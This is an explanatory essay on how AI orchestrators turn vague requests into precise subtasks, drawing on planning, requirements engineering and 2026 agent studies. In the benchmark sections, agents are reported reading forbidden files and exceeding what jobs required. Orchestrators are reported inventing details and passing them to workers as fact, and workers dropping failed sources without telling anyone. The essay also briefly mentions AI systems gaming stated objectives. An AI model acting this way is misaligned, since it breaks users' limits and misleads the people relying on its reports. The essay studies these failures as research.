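| **Complex** | Schedule staff at 12 branches for a year, with every rule listed and a formula for ranking schedules | Make the library's website easier for older readers |

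The staff schedule may involve hundreds of rules that affect one another, but two planners who applied the formula would agree on which of two schedules was better. Changing the header's color takes a few clicks, though two people could disagree at length about which color is appropriate. Because the header task is simple but underspecified, it has no natural place on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale.

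Changing one property can still change the other. If the librarian adds that no reader may lose a feature, fewer websites satisfy the request, so its openness in bits falls. The added constraint also makes the goal more complex, if complexity is measured by the constraints the system must satisfy. A worker's goal can therefore be exact without being simple. For example, an orchestrator could give one worker the entire staff schedule as a brief, which would be exact but very demanding.

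### Simon's architect

In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon asked how a computer could work on a problem as open as designing a house. He considered a problem well structured to the extent that it has features such as a definite test for any proposed solution, a way to represent every state and move the solver might consider, and accurate knowledge of what each move will do. The solver must also be able to use these with a practical amount of computation. Ill-structured problems lack some of these features, and Simon saw no sharp boundary between the two types.

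A problem can be ill structured even if its goal is clear. Chess players know exactly what winning means, but they can't work out every consequence of a move, so Simon regards a whole game as ill structured. He also doubts that proving theorems in formal logic is well structured, because the solver may need ideas from outside the original system. In the architect's problem, the goal is open as well.

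In Simon's example of designing a house, the client tells the architect the family's size and budget, which leaves most of the goal open. There is no definite test for a good house, and nobody could list every structure and material an architect might consider.

The architect makes progress by dividing the house into a floor plan and a structure, the structure into supports, roofing, outer walls and utilities, and the utilities into plumbing, heating and electricity. Working on each part reminds the architect of requirements that the client never mentioned, such as heating that keeps the house at 70°F even when it is −5°F outside. At any moment the architect is working on something with a fairly clear test of success, so Simon describes the problem as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large".

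Organizations divide problems in much the same way. Simon quotes a 1923 account by Sir Oswyn Murray of how the British navy designed a battleship. Senior officers described the speed, range, weapons and armor they wanted, and about fourteen departments worked out the details. The specialists in engines, guns, torpedoes and navigation each had a relatively well-structured task. Late in the process, the departments found that their requirements overlapped, and they met to agree on the compromises that would harm the ship least.

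Dividing the design of a house into subproblems does leave much less open within each one. Once the architect has chosen the walls, the type of heating and the indoor temperature, two engineers would calculate much the same size of boiler. But the client's request didn't determine those subproblems. Another architect might start with a courtyard, or with how the family spends its evenings, and arrive at equally clear subproblems and a very different house. In choosing the subproblems, the architect may settle much of what the client left open without noticing. Simon observes that even the order of work matters, since designing the facade before the floor plan produces a different kind of house from designing the floor plan first.

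Simon knew the objection that the real problem solving happens when someone structures a problem. He and Allen Newell had replied that, if this were true, only the first of several similar tasks would be a problem, because the solver could reuse the structure for the rest. That is a fair defense of the work of solving well-structured problems. But an architect who reuses a structure also repeats the choices built into it, whether or not they suit the next client. Simon accepted that much of the effort in solving problems goes into structuring them.

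Part of the goal also remains unspecified after the task is divided. Simon warns that architects tend to neglect how the pieces affect one another, and that work on a later piece can undo an earlier solution. The architect may never think of some requirements, so the finished house will meet them only by accident. The library's four briefs carry the same risk, because a worker could follow its brief perfectly and still make the advanced catalogue search harder to find.

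## How decomposition turns an open goal into precise tasks

An orchestrator makes several decisions on the way from a vague request to exact briefs. For the library's website they might go like this:

1. Interpret the request. "Older readers" becomes readers over 70, and "easier" becomes easier to read.
2. Choose success criteria. A page passes if its contrast is at least 4.5 to 1 and someone with eight years of schooling can follow it.
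3. Split the work into a list of pages, a contrast check, a rewrite and a test run.
4. Assign each task to a worker with suitable tools.
5. Fix the interfaces between the parts. The contrast checker needs page addresses in a form it can use, and two workers shouldn't edit the borrowing page at once.
6. Combine the results. If the plainer text is so long that the booking button drops off the first screen, somebody has to decide which matters more.

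The steps usually happen together. When an agent writes "Measure the contrast on those pages," it interprets the request, picks a criterion and splits off a task all at the same time.

Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, separate splitting a task from assigning its parts to workers. Their planner, a trained language model, divides the task without information about the available workers. A second program estimates how well those workers could handle each subtask, based on their results on a fixed set of test tasks. The planner uses this estimate to choose between, for example, a single worker, a debate among several, and a worker with reviewers. The second program then picks the particular workers. This separation helps Wu and Lu identify which decision caused a wrong answer, since the same split may fail with one worker on a hard subtask and succeed with three. But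 the planner still goes straight from the request to the subtasks, so it remains hard to tell whether it misread the request or split the task badly.

Agents don't always follow the plan they have written. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had models write a plan and then gave it to a general-purpose agent that chose one action at a time. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the agent carried out all the planned steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, and it usually did worse with longer plans. When software enforced the structure of the plan, success on a set of simulated household tasks rose from 48% to 92%. In these tests a model was following its own plan, so the figures may not apply to briefs for separate workers. Still, an assessor who wants to know how a system divided a goal should look at both the plan and what the agents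 did.

### Task networks

Planning researchers formalized task splitting long before language models. In a hierarchical task network (HTN), a task is either primitive, meaning an agent can carry it out directly, or abstract, meaning it needs splitting. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) gives the example of making soup, an abstract task that splits into picking up an onion, chopping it and cooking.

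The split comes from a method. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) defines a method as a pair

$$m = \langle c, tn \rangle,$$

where $c$ is an abstract task and $tn$ is a task network, which is a set of tasks with constraints on them, such as their order. The planner starts with an initial network, picks an abstract task in it, replaces that task with the contents of one of its methods, and repeats this until only primitive tasks remain. The result is a solution if an agent can carry out those tasks from the starting situation.

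In classical planning, the goal is a state of the world, like "the soup is hot", and anyone can compare the outcome with it. A hierarchical task network (HTN) has an initial task instead. *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019), a paper on planning competitions, compares HTN planning to a grammar, with abstract tasks expanding into actions much as a grammar's symbols expand into words. A plan can follow the methods perfectly without helping anyone, just as a grammatical sentence can be false.

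Suppose "make the website easier for older readers" is an abstract task with three methods: enlarge the type, rewrite the text in plain words, or put a telephone number on every page and train staff to answer it. Each method leads to a valid plan, but the results for the library are very different. In this network, "easier" means only what the list of methods allows. *HDDL* (2019) presents a language for writing down such problems, and in the standard form it describes, someone defines that list in advance. The person who wrote the methods therefore interpreted the request before the library made it.

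Some versions of the formalism let designers attach effects to abstract tasks. A designer could then require that a reader over 70 can book a room within three minutes, and the planner could check this. But the designer would already have replaced "easier" with a definite requirement.

### The refinement rule

Requirements engineers, who work out what a planned system has to do, have a test for whether a set of subgoals is good enough. In a method called KAOS, they split a goal until each part is the responsibility of a single agent, which may be a program, a device or a person. A subgoal that falls to the new software is a requirement ($R$), and one that falls to an agent outside it is an assumption ($As$). Domain properties ($D$) are facts that hold whatever the system does. According to van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2001), every goal $g$ must satisfy

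$$R, As, D \models g \quad \text{and} \quad R, As, D \not\models \text{false}.$$

The first part means that $g$ is true in every case where the requirements, assumptions and domain properties are all true. The second part requires that these statements not contradict each other, because contradictory statements entail everything, including $g$.

The test is useful even without formal logic. Suppose the orchestrator's goal is for all text on the twenty busiest pages to have a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1. One worker lists the pages, and another measures their contrast and reports the failures. Both could do this perfectly and the pale gray text would still be there, because nobody was told to change the colors. The orchestrator has to assign that task to another worker or do it itself when it combines the results.

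Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, developed patterns for dividing a goal into subgoals. Each pattern is valid for any goal of the right form, so engineers don't need a new proof each time. Van Lamsweerde applies one to a railway, where a train on one block of track must eventually reach the next. Two obvious subgoals are that the signal will turn to go and that a train with a go signal will advance. The pattern also requires the train to stay on its block until it reaches the next one. Otherwise, the signal could turn to go after the train had left the block some other way.

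An agent must also be able to achieve its subgoal. Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration* (2002), require that the agent can observe the conditions the goal depends on and control whatever the goal constrains. The goal also needs a deadline, because otherwise the agent could put it off forever without violating it.

Letier and van Lamsweerde give the example of an aircraft that should be able to use reverse thrust when it is moving along the runway. The autopilot can't observe that movement, so an engineer uses the turning of the wheels instead, which a sensor can detect. The sensor sends pulses to the autopilot, which enables reverse thrust. This split meets the goal only if the aircraft is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning, and they note that this can fail when a plane aquaplanes on a wet runway.

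Similarly, the library's contrast checker can measure a ratio but not whether an 88-year-old reader finds the page comfortable, so the orchestrator has to assume that a page with enough contrast is comfortable to read. The assumption fails for anyone who sees the text clearly but doesn't know what "authenticate your account" means.

### Replacing the open goal

Before anyone can apply the refinement rule, $g$ has to be definite. Van Lamsweerde, in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems* (2012), takes an ambulance service that should reach an incident "in time" and writes the goal as

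$$\text{IncidentReported} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\leq 14\ \text{min}}\ \text{AmbulanceOnScene},$$

which means that an ambulance arrives within 14 minutes of every report. An engineer can now split the goal. If the service assigns an ambulance within 3 minutes and an assigned ambulance arrives within 11, the two subgoals entail the parent.

Whether 14 minutes is "in time" is a separate matter. It may be fine for a broken wrist but far too long for someone whose heart has stopped. The proof would be equally sound for 40 minutes, with 10 to assign an ambulance and 30 to drive. For an open request $G$ and a definite replacement $g'$, decomposition has two parts:

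$$G \;\xrightarrow{\text{choice}}\; g' \;\xrightarrow{\text{refinement}}\; g_1, \dots, g_n$$

The rule applies only to the second arrow, from a goal to its parts. Strictly speaking, an orchestrator that goes from "easier for older readers" to a contrast ratio has replaced the original goal with a different one, then broken the new goal into parts.

KAOS also includes goals like "easier". Van Lamsweerde calls them soft goals, meaning that nobody can establish in a clear-cut way whether they have been met, and uses them to compare alternative designs. For example, larger type might help with "easier" but harm "keep the front page short". In 2001 he still considered the choice among alternative ways to split a goal largely an open problem.

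Other accounts of requirements have the same gap. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) describes an influential one by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in which the requirements $R$ are the problem and the engineer solves it by finding assumptions $K$ and a specification $S$ such that $K, S \vdash R$. *Mixed-Variable Requirements Roadmaps and their Role in the Requirements Engineering* (2011) objects that this gives no basis for comparing two specifications that both work, and points to a revised version with soft goals and preferences. The revised version would help the library choose between two websites, but only after somebody had written down the library's preferences.

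Formal language doesn't remove the problem either. *A Never-Ending Story* (2025) repeats a dialogue by Zave and Jackson in which Able writes a formula stating that anyone enrolled in a course is a student. Baker doubts that only students enroll, and Able answers that by "student" he means anyone enrolled in a course. The formula is exact, but it may not match the university's idea of a student. An orchestrator could likewise define an older reader as anyone who opens the large-print catalogue, and every later step would be precise but apply to the wrong people.

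Van Lamsweerde distinguishes verification, which checks that the requirements entail the goals, from validation, which can use concrete scenarios to test whether the goals are the right ones. For example, the orchestrator could describe to the librarian a scenario in which a woman of 82 opens the borrowing page and reads it easily but can't find the telephone number. If the librarian objects, $g'$ is wrong, even if its subgoals have been proved to entail it.

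### Splitting as results arrive

Simon's architect discovered new requirements while working on the parts of the house, and some current agent systems likewise leave some of the splitting until work has begun. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task network but drops the fixed library of methods. Instead, a language model called the Planner writes each split during the run. It can mark one task as dependent on another and wait for the first task's result before splitting the second. Each task that needs no further splitting gets its own orchestrator, which sends out workers to research or verify and combines their reports.

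One test question asks when a radio station first broadcast, and the search starts from a 1993 supplement to a role-playing game. Once the system had found the supplement's four authors, the Planner wrote a task to check which of them had published a children's book in 2015. Another version of the system had to finish its plan before doing any research, so it searched for all children's authors with role-playing credits and then compared them with the supplement's authors. Both versions found the right year, 1980, but the first used 15 workers and the second used 20.

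Each version answered 200 such questions once. The version that waited for results got 184 right, and the version that planned everything in advance got 181. Eight questions were answered correctly only by the first version and five only by the second, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The first version's speed advantage was more noticeable, with a median time of 25 minutes against 30. If a plan doesn't lead to an answer, the Planner can also build a new plan from the evidence so far. It did this on 35 of the questions and eventually got 27 of them right.

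The software checks that the subtasks cover the parent task and that no two of them wait for each other. The coverage check resembles the refinement rule, but it compares descriptions in ordinary language and does not prove coverage. Deng and colleagues also use "AND" more loosely than van Lamsweerde. In KAOS, achieving every subgoal guarantees the parent goal, whereas in HTN-Orchestrate the parent task just waits until every subtask has finished. A subtask can finish with its question unresolved.

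How a task is split could change what counts as success for the library's request, because it lacks the answer key or marking scheme that all five benchmarks come with. If the contrast check found nothing wrong, the Planner might turn to wording; if it found hundreds of faults, the whole project might become about color. Splitting the task late lets the system respond to what it finds on the website, but the meaning of "easier" then depends on those findings.

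*LCM* (Ehrlich and Blackman, 2026) addresses a different risk, which is that an agent hands its entire task to another agent, which hands it on again, and nobody does the work. In this system, a worker that wants to delegate has to state which part it is handing over and which part it will do itself. If it can't name anything it will keep, the software rejects the request and tells it to do the task itself. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that delegation must therefore end even without a fixed depth limit, because each level passes on less than it received. This depends on workers keeping something substantial, but a worker that kept only the formatting of the final reply would seem to satisfy the rule.

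The rule doesn't apply to the agent at the top, to agents that can only read, or to splits into parallel tasks. The agent at the top could therefore pass the library's whole request to one worker when the goal is most open. Further down, each handoff gives the next agent less work but doesn't necessarily make the goal more precise. "Make the booking page easier for older readers" covers one page instead of a whole website, but "easier" is as unclear as before.

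### Splitting until somebody can check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", in which an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can verify its outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the task until every piece can be verified with an available method, such as an automated test or a formal proof.

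If the delegating agent can test a worker's output, it doesn't have to trust the worker, and it can replace one that fails early on. The library's test run already works this way.

Now suppose the librarian adds that the booking page should feel welcoming to someone who has never booked anything online. The system splits this subjective goal into type size, contrast, sentence length and number of clicks, which a program can measure. A page could pass all four checks and still put off a nervous reader with the word "confirm". Under the refinement rule, the four pieces entail the original goal only if we assume that every page that passes feels welcoming, and the librarian wanted to find out whether that is true.

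Some subjective tasks can't be made objective just by splitting them. Dividing "design a compelling logo" into a shape, a typeface and a color produces three matters of taste, plus the question of whether they go together. A task becomes checkable only when somebody replaces a matter of taste with a measurement. An orchestrator that must keep splitting until every task is checkable therefore has a reason to prefer interpretations that already have a test. For example, it will tend to interpret "easier" as a matter of contrast rather than confidence, because there is a formula for contrast.

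Tomašev and colleagues offer ways to limit this. They use the logo as an example of a task that typically needs a person to say what is valuable, with repeated rounds of feedback, and their splitting step can reserve pieces for humans. They also discuss how an AI system can score well on a stated objective in ways that defeat the designer's intent. But their rule, as worded, calls for splitting a hard-to-verify task further and includes no condition for stopping to ask a person.

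A goal that is hard to check can still be tested. The library could invite five people over 80 to book a room and watch where they get stuck. That would take an afternoon and test the goal far more directly than measuring a contrast ratio. Since the cost of checking a task is one of the grounds for splitting it further, applying that rule strictly could remove the best test available. Contract-first decomposition seems to favor what is easy to check, and the bias would be smaller if the top-level goal kept its own test alongside the tests for its parts.

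### Seven bits of openness

Entropy can measure how much each participant decides. Suppose the library's request leaves four questions open, their answers are independent, and each question's possible answers are equally likely.

| Who settles it | Question | Possible answers | Bits settled | Bits left |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The librarian, when the orchestrator asks | Which readers count as older? | 4 | 2 | 5 |
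| The orchestrator | Which kind of improvement comes first? | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| A worker | Should the page say "renew" or "keep for longer"? | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Final assembly | Does the advanced catalogue search stay on the front page? | 2 | 1 | 0 |

There are $4 \times 8 \times 2 \times 2 = 128$ combinations of answers, and $\log_2 128 = 7$, so the request starts with 7 bits of openness. The four contributions add up because of the chain rule for entropy:

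$$H(X_1, X_2, X_3, X_4) = H(X_1) + H(X_2 \mid X_1) + H(X_3 \mid X_1, X_2) + H(X_4 \mid X_1, X_2, X_3)$$

Here $H(X_2 \mid X_1)$ is the average entropy left in the second answer once the first is known. When the answers are independent, knowing one doesn't reduce the entropy of the others, so the sum is $2 + 3 + 1 + 1$.

In practice, the answers often depend on one another. Suppose one of the eight improvements is a simpler front page, which always removes the advanced search, while the other seven leave it equally likely to be kept or removed. The last term falls to $\frac{7}{8} \times 1 = 0.875$ bits and the total to 6.875. An orchestrator that chose the simpler front page would also have decided to remove the advanced search, perhaps without considering the local historian.

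The count also depends on which possible answers the analyst lists and how probable each one is. If nine libraries in ten would prefer "keep for longer", that question adds only 0.47 bits to the count. The 7 bits describe one model of the request, and another analyst could reasonably arrive at 5 or 12.

When the website goes live, no bits are left, because the site embodies some answer to every question. That doesn't mean the answers are right. Suppose the librarian had a preference on all four points but expressed only the one about age, and everyone else guessed. The chance that the website matches all the preferences is

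$$\frac{1}{8} \times \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{32}.$$

In the other 31 cases, the system has settled just as many bits. If the librarian has never thought about "renew", a worker can settle the question, but no answer is right or wrong by her wishes.

### What a worker can learn from its brief

To settle a question as the librarian intended, a worker needs information about her intention. Let $X$ be her intended answer, $B$ the brief and $Y$ the worker's choice. The information that the brief carries about her answer is the reduction in uncertainty it brings,

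$$I(X;B) = H(X) - H(X \mid B),$$

which information theorists call mutual information. If the worker sees only the brief, her intention can affect its choice only through the brief. The data processing inequality then gives

$$I(X;Y) \leq I(X;B).$$

The proof is short. The chain rule allows two ways to write the information that $B$ and $Y$ together carry about $X$:

$$I(X;B) + I(X;Y \mid B) = I(X;Y) + I(X;B \mid Y)$$

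Given the brief, the worker's choice reveals nothing more about the librarian's intention, so the second term on the left is zero. Mutual information is never negative, so $I(X;Y)$ can't exceed $I(X;B)$.

Suppose the librarian is equally likely to prefer "renew" or "keep for longer". If the brief contains no clue about her preference, it carries zero bits of information about that preference, and any worker, however capable, will match it half the time. If the brief includes a hint about her taste that is right nine times in ten, it carries about 0.53 bits, and a worker that follows the hint will be right 90% of the time, which is the best any worker could do with that brief.

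The starting probabilities should include what a worker's model learned about libraries during training. If the model learned that most libraries prefer plain words, the two answers were never equally likely for the worker. It can then guess well without a hint, but it still can't tell whether this librarian is an exception.

The limit can be much higher when a worker has other sources of information. A Claude Code worker may load a project file in which the staff have recorded their preferences. A worker might also find an old email from the librarian on the server, or be able to ask her. With such a source $Z$, the limit becomes $I(X;Y) \leq I(X;B,Z)$.

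The same limit applies to the orchestrator one step earlier. If it has only the request, its briefs can't contain more about the librarian's intention than the request does, however many agents analyze it. Deng and colleagues give the original task to the orchestrator of every subtask and the original constraints to the workers that do research. This makes it less likely that part of the request is lost before the last brief, but it doesn't recover anything the librarian left out.

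The inequality limits how much information a brief can hold but not how usable that information is, so it isn't an argument against orchestrators. A worker might need an hour to learn from a long correspondence that the librarian dislikes jargon, whereas an orchestrator can state it in the brief in four words.

Bits of openness don't measure goal complexity, because a simple goal can be open and a complex one exact. A request to color one spreadsheet header in any of 128 equally likely shades has 7 bits of openness, the same as the library's goal. We therefore shouldn't credit the worker that chose "renew" with a seventh of the complexity of the library's goal. The number of bits also falls to zero as the work proceeds, but the conflict between older readers and the local historian remains part of the goal.

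## What users, designers and orchestrators settle before work begins

An orchestrator can ask the librarian about what her request leaves out, such as whether the advanced catalogue search has to stay. If it doesn't ask, it follows its designers' instructions for such cases, and if those don't cover the point, it guesses. All of this can happen before any worker starts.

### What a question is worth

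Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measure a question by how much the answer should improve the result:

$$V(a \mid h) = \mathbb{E}_{o \mid h,a}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h,a,o]\Big] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid h]$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the question, $o$ the user's answer, $y$ the result the system delivers and $U(y)$ its value to the user. The first term is the expected value of the best result the system could choose after hearing the answer, and the second is that of the best result it could choose without asking.

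Suppose the orchestrator thinks there is an 80% chance that the librarian wants to keep the advanced search, and a wrong choice would take ten hours to repair. Asking her would save an expected $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ hours of repairs, far more than the minute she needs to reply. The orchestrator may also think she is equally likely to want a page to say "renew" or "keep for longer", but if a wrong word takes two minutes to change, asking would save an expected one minute. The orchestrator should therefore ask about the search, even though the question about wording has higher entropy (1 bit against 0.72).

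Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask valuable questions. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each and had another model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. Qwen then questioned a simulated user with access to the full description and was rewarded for each hidden detail that appeared in its final version. With one question allowed per hidden detail, training raised the share of details it recovered on new photographs from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, the trained model recovered 13.6% and the untrained one 14.8%, so the improvement came from asking questions, not better guessing.

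The researchers then tested both models with 76 people, who each looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered questions for as long as they wished. With the trained model, people answered an average of 2.81 questions instead of 4.90, finished about a minute and a half sooner and got closer matches. The questions were longer, though, and the whole exchange took 267 words instead of 195. People could also answer almost any question by looking at the photograph, while the librarian has no finished website to look at.

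### Unclear goals and unclear constraints

Without an answer, an agent can go wrong in different ways depending on what the user left out. For AM-Bench, published in October 2026, Huang and colleagues wrote one complete and six incomplete versions of 48 tasks. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and carries out its tool calls), for a total of 20,160 runs. They checked whether the agent finished the task and, separately, whether it obeyed the constraints in the complete version, including any they had removed from its instructions.

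| What the agent received | Finished (%) | Obeyed constraints (%) | Both (%) | Both, if users had answered its questions (%, estimate) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete instructions | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
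| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

On average, an unclear goal cut completion by 57.2 percentage points, but most agents with unclear goals still followed the rules. Unclear constraints cut compliance by 73.0 points and completion by only 2.1. One task required the agent to set a directory's access permissions without reading a forbidden credentials file, and an agent that read the file failed even if it set the permissions correctly. When the instructions left out the constraint, every run that finished the task broke it.

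The size of that second drop partly reflects the tools Huang and colleagues supplied, some of which gave access to protected information or acted outside the permitted limits. Agents therefore had many chances to break a rule they had never seen. Tasks with fewer such tools would probably produce fewer violations. Even so, a finished task is poor evidence that an agent respected an unstated limit. If nobody tells the library's system that readers must not lose any features, the website can pass every test and launch on time without the search feature the historian uses.

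Agents in AM-Bench could ask questions, but nobody replied. To estimate what replies would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the outcome of each run in which the agent asked something:

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)J + CF$$

$J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it didn't, $C$ is 1 if the agent asked a question, and $F$ is the average success of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. The calculation generously assumes that a reply would have supplied everything missing. Even so, success rose by only about 3 points when constraints were unclear, compared with 24.1 points when goals were missing.

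The agents rarely asked about constraints. An agent that doesn't know what to produce soon gets stuck, but one that doesn't know a file is forbidden can finish without any sign of trouble. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first which operations and data are permitted. An ambiguous goal also gained much less than a missing one (6.6 points), probably because agents that found a plausible reading of the request saw less reason to ask.

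### The defaults that designers choose

Whether an agent asks the user a question depends partly on the agent's designers. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents routine jobs in running software, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service. They wrote each of 69 jobs in 32 ways, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action and identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked a question in 31.8% of runs under the Codex harness and 10.5% under the OpenCode harness.

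Ji and colleagues suspect that the Codex harness has a built-in tool for asking the user, which would make asking an obvious next step, but they didn't test this. The extra questions also didn't come with fewer harmful actions. The model acted on the wrong target or went beyond what the job required in 32.6% of runs under Codex and 32.2% under OpenCode. The questions seem to have replaced safe successes, which fell from 25.3% to 15.5%, and runs that ended in a plan or a trial run. An agent can ask in cases it would have handled well and still act rashly in dangerous ones.

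How often an agent asks also depends on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs under OpenCode and 44.5% under Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% under OpenCode. In AM-Bench, harnesses differed more than models did, mainly because of NullClaw, under which agents asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% under the other three harnesses. A single line of a prompt can also have a large effect. One model asked twice as many questions when Pu and colleagues described the user as waiting to answer instead of busy.

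Agents in Ji and colleagues' study asked questions more often as the target became less clear, but a vaguer intention didn't have the same steady effect. With Haiku under Claude Code, the share of runs with a question rose to 63.1% as the intention became vaguer, then fell to 49.6% for the vaguest wording. Ji and colleagues point out that a missing target suggests an obvious question, such as which of three branches to delete, while a vague intention doesn't. If orchestrators behave the same way, the library's orchestrator is more likely to ask which pages to change than what "easier" means.

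When an agent doesn't ask and has no instructions for the case, it relies on what its model learned in training. Wen and colleagues sorted the responses of three research agents by whether they asked the user, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing a gap. The table covers the vaguest questions, from which the researchers had removed or blurred every important detail they could. Each range gives the lowest and highest percentage across three sets of questions.

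| Agent | Asked the user (%) | Stated an assumption (%) | Showed no sign of noticing (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

One question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsil operation. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients coughing up blood, and its score for meeting the original need fell from 0.83 to 0.42. When they removed the severity from a question about treating moderate-to-severe eczema, the agent still discussed severe cases and kept its perfect score. A default works well when it happens to match what the user wanted, but the user may have no way to tell whether it does.

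Stating an assumption at least lets the user spot a wrong one, but it didn't protect the quality of the answers. For three of the four kinds of omission, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no sign of noticing the omission. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the larger gaps, which are harder to guess correctly, so the comparison doesn't show that stating assumptions makes answers worse.

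AM-Bench and the studies by Ji and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues all tested single agents, so applying their results to orchestrators is an inference. An orchestrator receives a user's request much as these agents did, and it may run on the same model and harness. But unlike them, it can write its guess into a brief and leave another agent to act on it.

Designers also write rules for those briefs. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, requires its orchestrator to make every prompt to a worker self-contained. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) requires its main agent to provide a specific, actionable subtask with relevant context. Both rules help workers that see little besides the brief, but an orchestrator can also meet them by making up a missing detail, which is quicker than finding it out.

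### A precise brief for the wrong task

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested real orchestrators on requests that should be very easy to divide. Each request asked for a few separate facts from one of four datasets: publication years of books, ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, growth rates of national economies, and launch years of products. In each dataset, some requests concerned facts from before the models' training cutoffs (the dates their training data ends), and the others concerned facts from after them.

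The split was even for growth rates and products, but only 20 requests were about new books, compared with 120 about older ones, and only 12 were about recent Nobel Prizes, compared with 34 about earlier ones.

The researchers ran four models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B) in four set-ups:

- With no tools, one model answered from memory.
- As a single agent, one model searched the web itself.
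- Under forced delegation, an orchestrator without web access had to send each item to a worker that could search.
- Under optional delegation, the orchestrator could answer the items it knew and send out the rest.

The orchestrator and its workers ran on the same model, and the orchestrator saw only the workers' final answers. The table gives the average share of correct items.

| Set-up | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
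|---|---:|---:|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Forced delegation did as well as a single agent on older facts but 9 points worse on newer ones. The workers could together make twice as many searches as the single agent, so a tighter search budget can't explain the gap. The effect varied widely between models. On growth rates for 2025, GPT-5 scored 0.89 as a single agent and 0.35 under forced delegation, whereas Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons.

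The details that orchestrators added to their briefs partly explain this. The book requests asked for the release year of each title on a list, without saying what kind of work each title was. Under forced delegation, GPT-5 stated the kind of work in up to 98% of its first briefs about older books. These additions were correct 93% of the time for older books, but 6% of the time for books from 2026. When it added an author, it was right 95% of the time for older books and never for new ones, although it added authors much less often for new books.

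One of the titles was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its worker to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The worker correctly reported 2015, but that was the wrong answer for the user. For *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, GPT-5 asked the worker for the most notable film or short film with that title. The worker saw the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and GPT-5 put that year in the final answer.

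In both cases the request left one point open, and the orchestrator filled it in with a plausible detail and passed that on as fact. The brief about the song left nothing open, so its entropy was zero, but the worker learned less from it about the user's intention than it would have from the title alone, which could still have led it to the novel. Stojanovska and colleagues had instructed their orchestrators to make every subproblem self-contained. They didn't run the test without that instruction, so it's unclear whether the instruction encouraged the false details.

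Single agents made the same kind of mistake less often. When GPT-5 did its own search and specified the kind of work, it was right for 63% of the new books. Its context also included its earlier guess alongside the search results, which makes a conflict between them easier to notice. A worker doesn't have that history and may reasonably treat everything in its brief as what the user wants.

Banning orchestrators from adding details would also do harm. One orchestrator correctly added the author Kristen Ashley to a brief about *Sebring*, which helped the worker find the right book. A better rule might be to separate what the user stated from what the orchestrator assumes. For example, a brief could give the title and say that it may be a song, but that the user didn't specify this.

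False details can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5's largest losses were on growth rates, which are identified by a country and a year and so are hard to confuse. Failed page visits seem to have contributed too. When a website refused access to a page, single agents still got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation, because a worker could give up without telling the orchestrator which source had failed. When the researchers instructed workers to report such failures, GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates under forced delegation rose from 0.35 to 0.44, but gpt-oss-120b's fell from 0.73 to 0.64.

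Orchestrators sometimes relied too much on their own memory. When delegation was optional, they answered 21% of items without using a worker. In one of these cases, gpt-oss-120b dated a 2018 novel to 2021. In another run, a worker correctly dated *A Gathering of Shadows* to 2016, but the orchestrator rejected the answer because its own memory gave 2022. Such rejections were rare. More often, orchestrators sent out a task again after a worker had already got it right.

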